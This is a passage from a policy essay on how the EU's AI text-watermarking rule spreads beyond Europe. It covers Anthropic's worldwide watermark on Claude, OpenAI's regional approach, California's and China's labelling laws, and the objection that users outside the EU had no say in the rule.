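According to Barnes & Thornburg, a company that breaks California's Act can face a civil penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Claude probably has enough users to come under the Act. The Act may therefore have given Anthropic another reason to attach Content Credentials to images, video and audio, but no reason to change the wording of a text.

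OpenAI's plan supports this conclusion. The company could hardly leave its American users' text unmarked by default if California required a watermark in it.

China's rules took effect in September 2025, eleven months before the EU duty. They require a metadata label, which is lost when someone copies the words into an email, so it can't replace a watermark in the text. Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, and it released no watermarked model during those eleven months.

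The three laws could still reinforce one another. Bradford describes cases in which different countries have the strictest rules on different points. A company that can't divide its product may then follow the strictest rule on each point, and so meet a higher overall standard than any single regulator demanded. A developer that wanted one product for Europe, California and China might combine a text watermark with detailed metadata and visible labels. OpenAI's regional plan makes that outcome look less likely for text.

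A de jure Brussels effect would require a government outside the EU to adopt a rule like Article 50(2), requiring machine-readable marks in text as well as in images, audio and video. California's Act isn't a copy of that rule because it doesn't cover text. Its provisions on images, audio and video resemble the EU's, but this doesn't show that California's legislators took the idea from Brussels, since politicians in both places were responding to the same problem.

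Siegmann and Anderljung thought China was more likely than the United States to copy parts of the AI Act, since it had modelled earlier laws on the EU's. They added that China had already adopted some AI rules, which left less to copy. China's labelling rules emphasize metadata, which suggests a somewhat different approach to text from the EU's.

Under Bradford's theory, one way Anthropic's decision could lead to new laws is by giving the company a reason to lobby for them. Anthropic now sells marked text in the United States in competition with a company whose text is unmarked by default, so it would benefit from an American law that required everybody to use a watermark. Anthropic didn't call for such a law in its August post. It said it was still considering how to limit its watermark by region, and it has less reason to lobby for watermarking while it hopes to narrow the practice than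 if it had accepted it permanently.

### Users who had no vote

The political complaint, which GeekWire made in August, is that an EU rule affects Claude users worldwide. A user in Toronto can't turn the watermark off, even though she can't vote in European elections and no institution that answers to her, including the Canadian parliament, adopted the rule.

People made similar complaints about the EU long before chatbots existed. Bradford quotes Lawrence Kogan, a critic of its environmental and food rules, who accused the EU of "environmental cultural imperialism". A review of her book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, argues that the EU regulates on the mere prospect of a market failure, often without adding up the costs in advance, and that the ability to export its standards has encouraged it to regulate more. If that is right, people outside the EU are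 in a poor position, because European politicians don't need their votes and have little reason to consider the costs to them.

The EU's answer is that it applies the same rules to everyone who sells in its market and requires nothing of companies that don't. Bradford largely accepted this in 2014, calling the worldwide spread of EU rules mainly an accidental result of building a common market in Europe. By 2021 she had qualified this account, saying that the effect had long been largely unintended but had proved useful to the Commission, because it gives EU rules more influence and protects European companies from competitors with laxer standards.

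The EU does not seem to have wanted to control chatbot text outside its borders. The Commission used its guidelines to narrow the Act's reach, and the code's marking commitment covers only systems that a signatory offers in the EU.

The other defence is that Anthropic made its own choice. This was harder to argue in August, when the company said it had no durable alternative and nobody had shown otherwise. Since October, OpenAI's plan has provided an example of one. For the Toronto user, the watermark is much like any other change to Claude that she had no say in, and she can switch to a competitor.

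That defence has limits. Bradford describes companies in this position as responding to "involuntary incentives", since they would often prefer another rule but find it sensible to adapt. The EU created the incentive here. It published the final code less than eight weeks before the duty began, and it kept a rule about output "used in the Union" whose limits are still unclear. Anthropic is responsible for choosing not to offer other regions an unmarked version, but a clearer law and more time might have led it to choose differently.

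How much this matters depends partly on whether the watermark is harmful. Uuk reports that Bontcheva and another co-chair, the computer scientist Dino Pedreschi, defended the code against the charge that it makes AI writing worse, as did a Commission spokesperson. Bontcheva said that quality suffers only in very short texts. John Gruber, writing on Daring Fireball, considers it unacceptable for a tool to give up even "an iota" of clarity or quality to embed hidden clues about where a text came from. His objection would apply equally if the US Congress had written the rule and every user had been able to vote on it.

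Supporters can also argue that people everywhere gain from knowing where a text came from, and much of what Europeans read comes from abroad. Ashley Casovan, of the privacy association IAPP, told POLITICO that people would go from guessing whether something is AI-generated to seeing a verified symbol, according to Uuk's summary. But a text watermark gives ordinary readers no symbol to see, so for now the benefit is mostly theoretical. Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge said in the same article that providers would have to work with online platforms to make such marks visible.

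People outside Europe who accept a watermark for the sake of readers therefore currently get little in return. Anthropic could improve this without a change in the law by letting civil society groups outside the EU apply to use its detector.

The US government doesn't appear to have taken a prominent public position on the watermark by early December. Bradford thought that foreign governments could do little about the spread of EU rules, because the only way to displace a strict standard is to adopt a stricter one. Americans who object to text watermarks don't need a stricter US rule, because Anthropic is free to stop marking text that people write and use in the United States, and it has said that it is looking for a way to do so.
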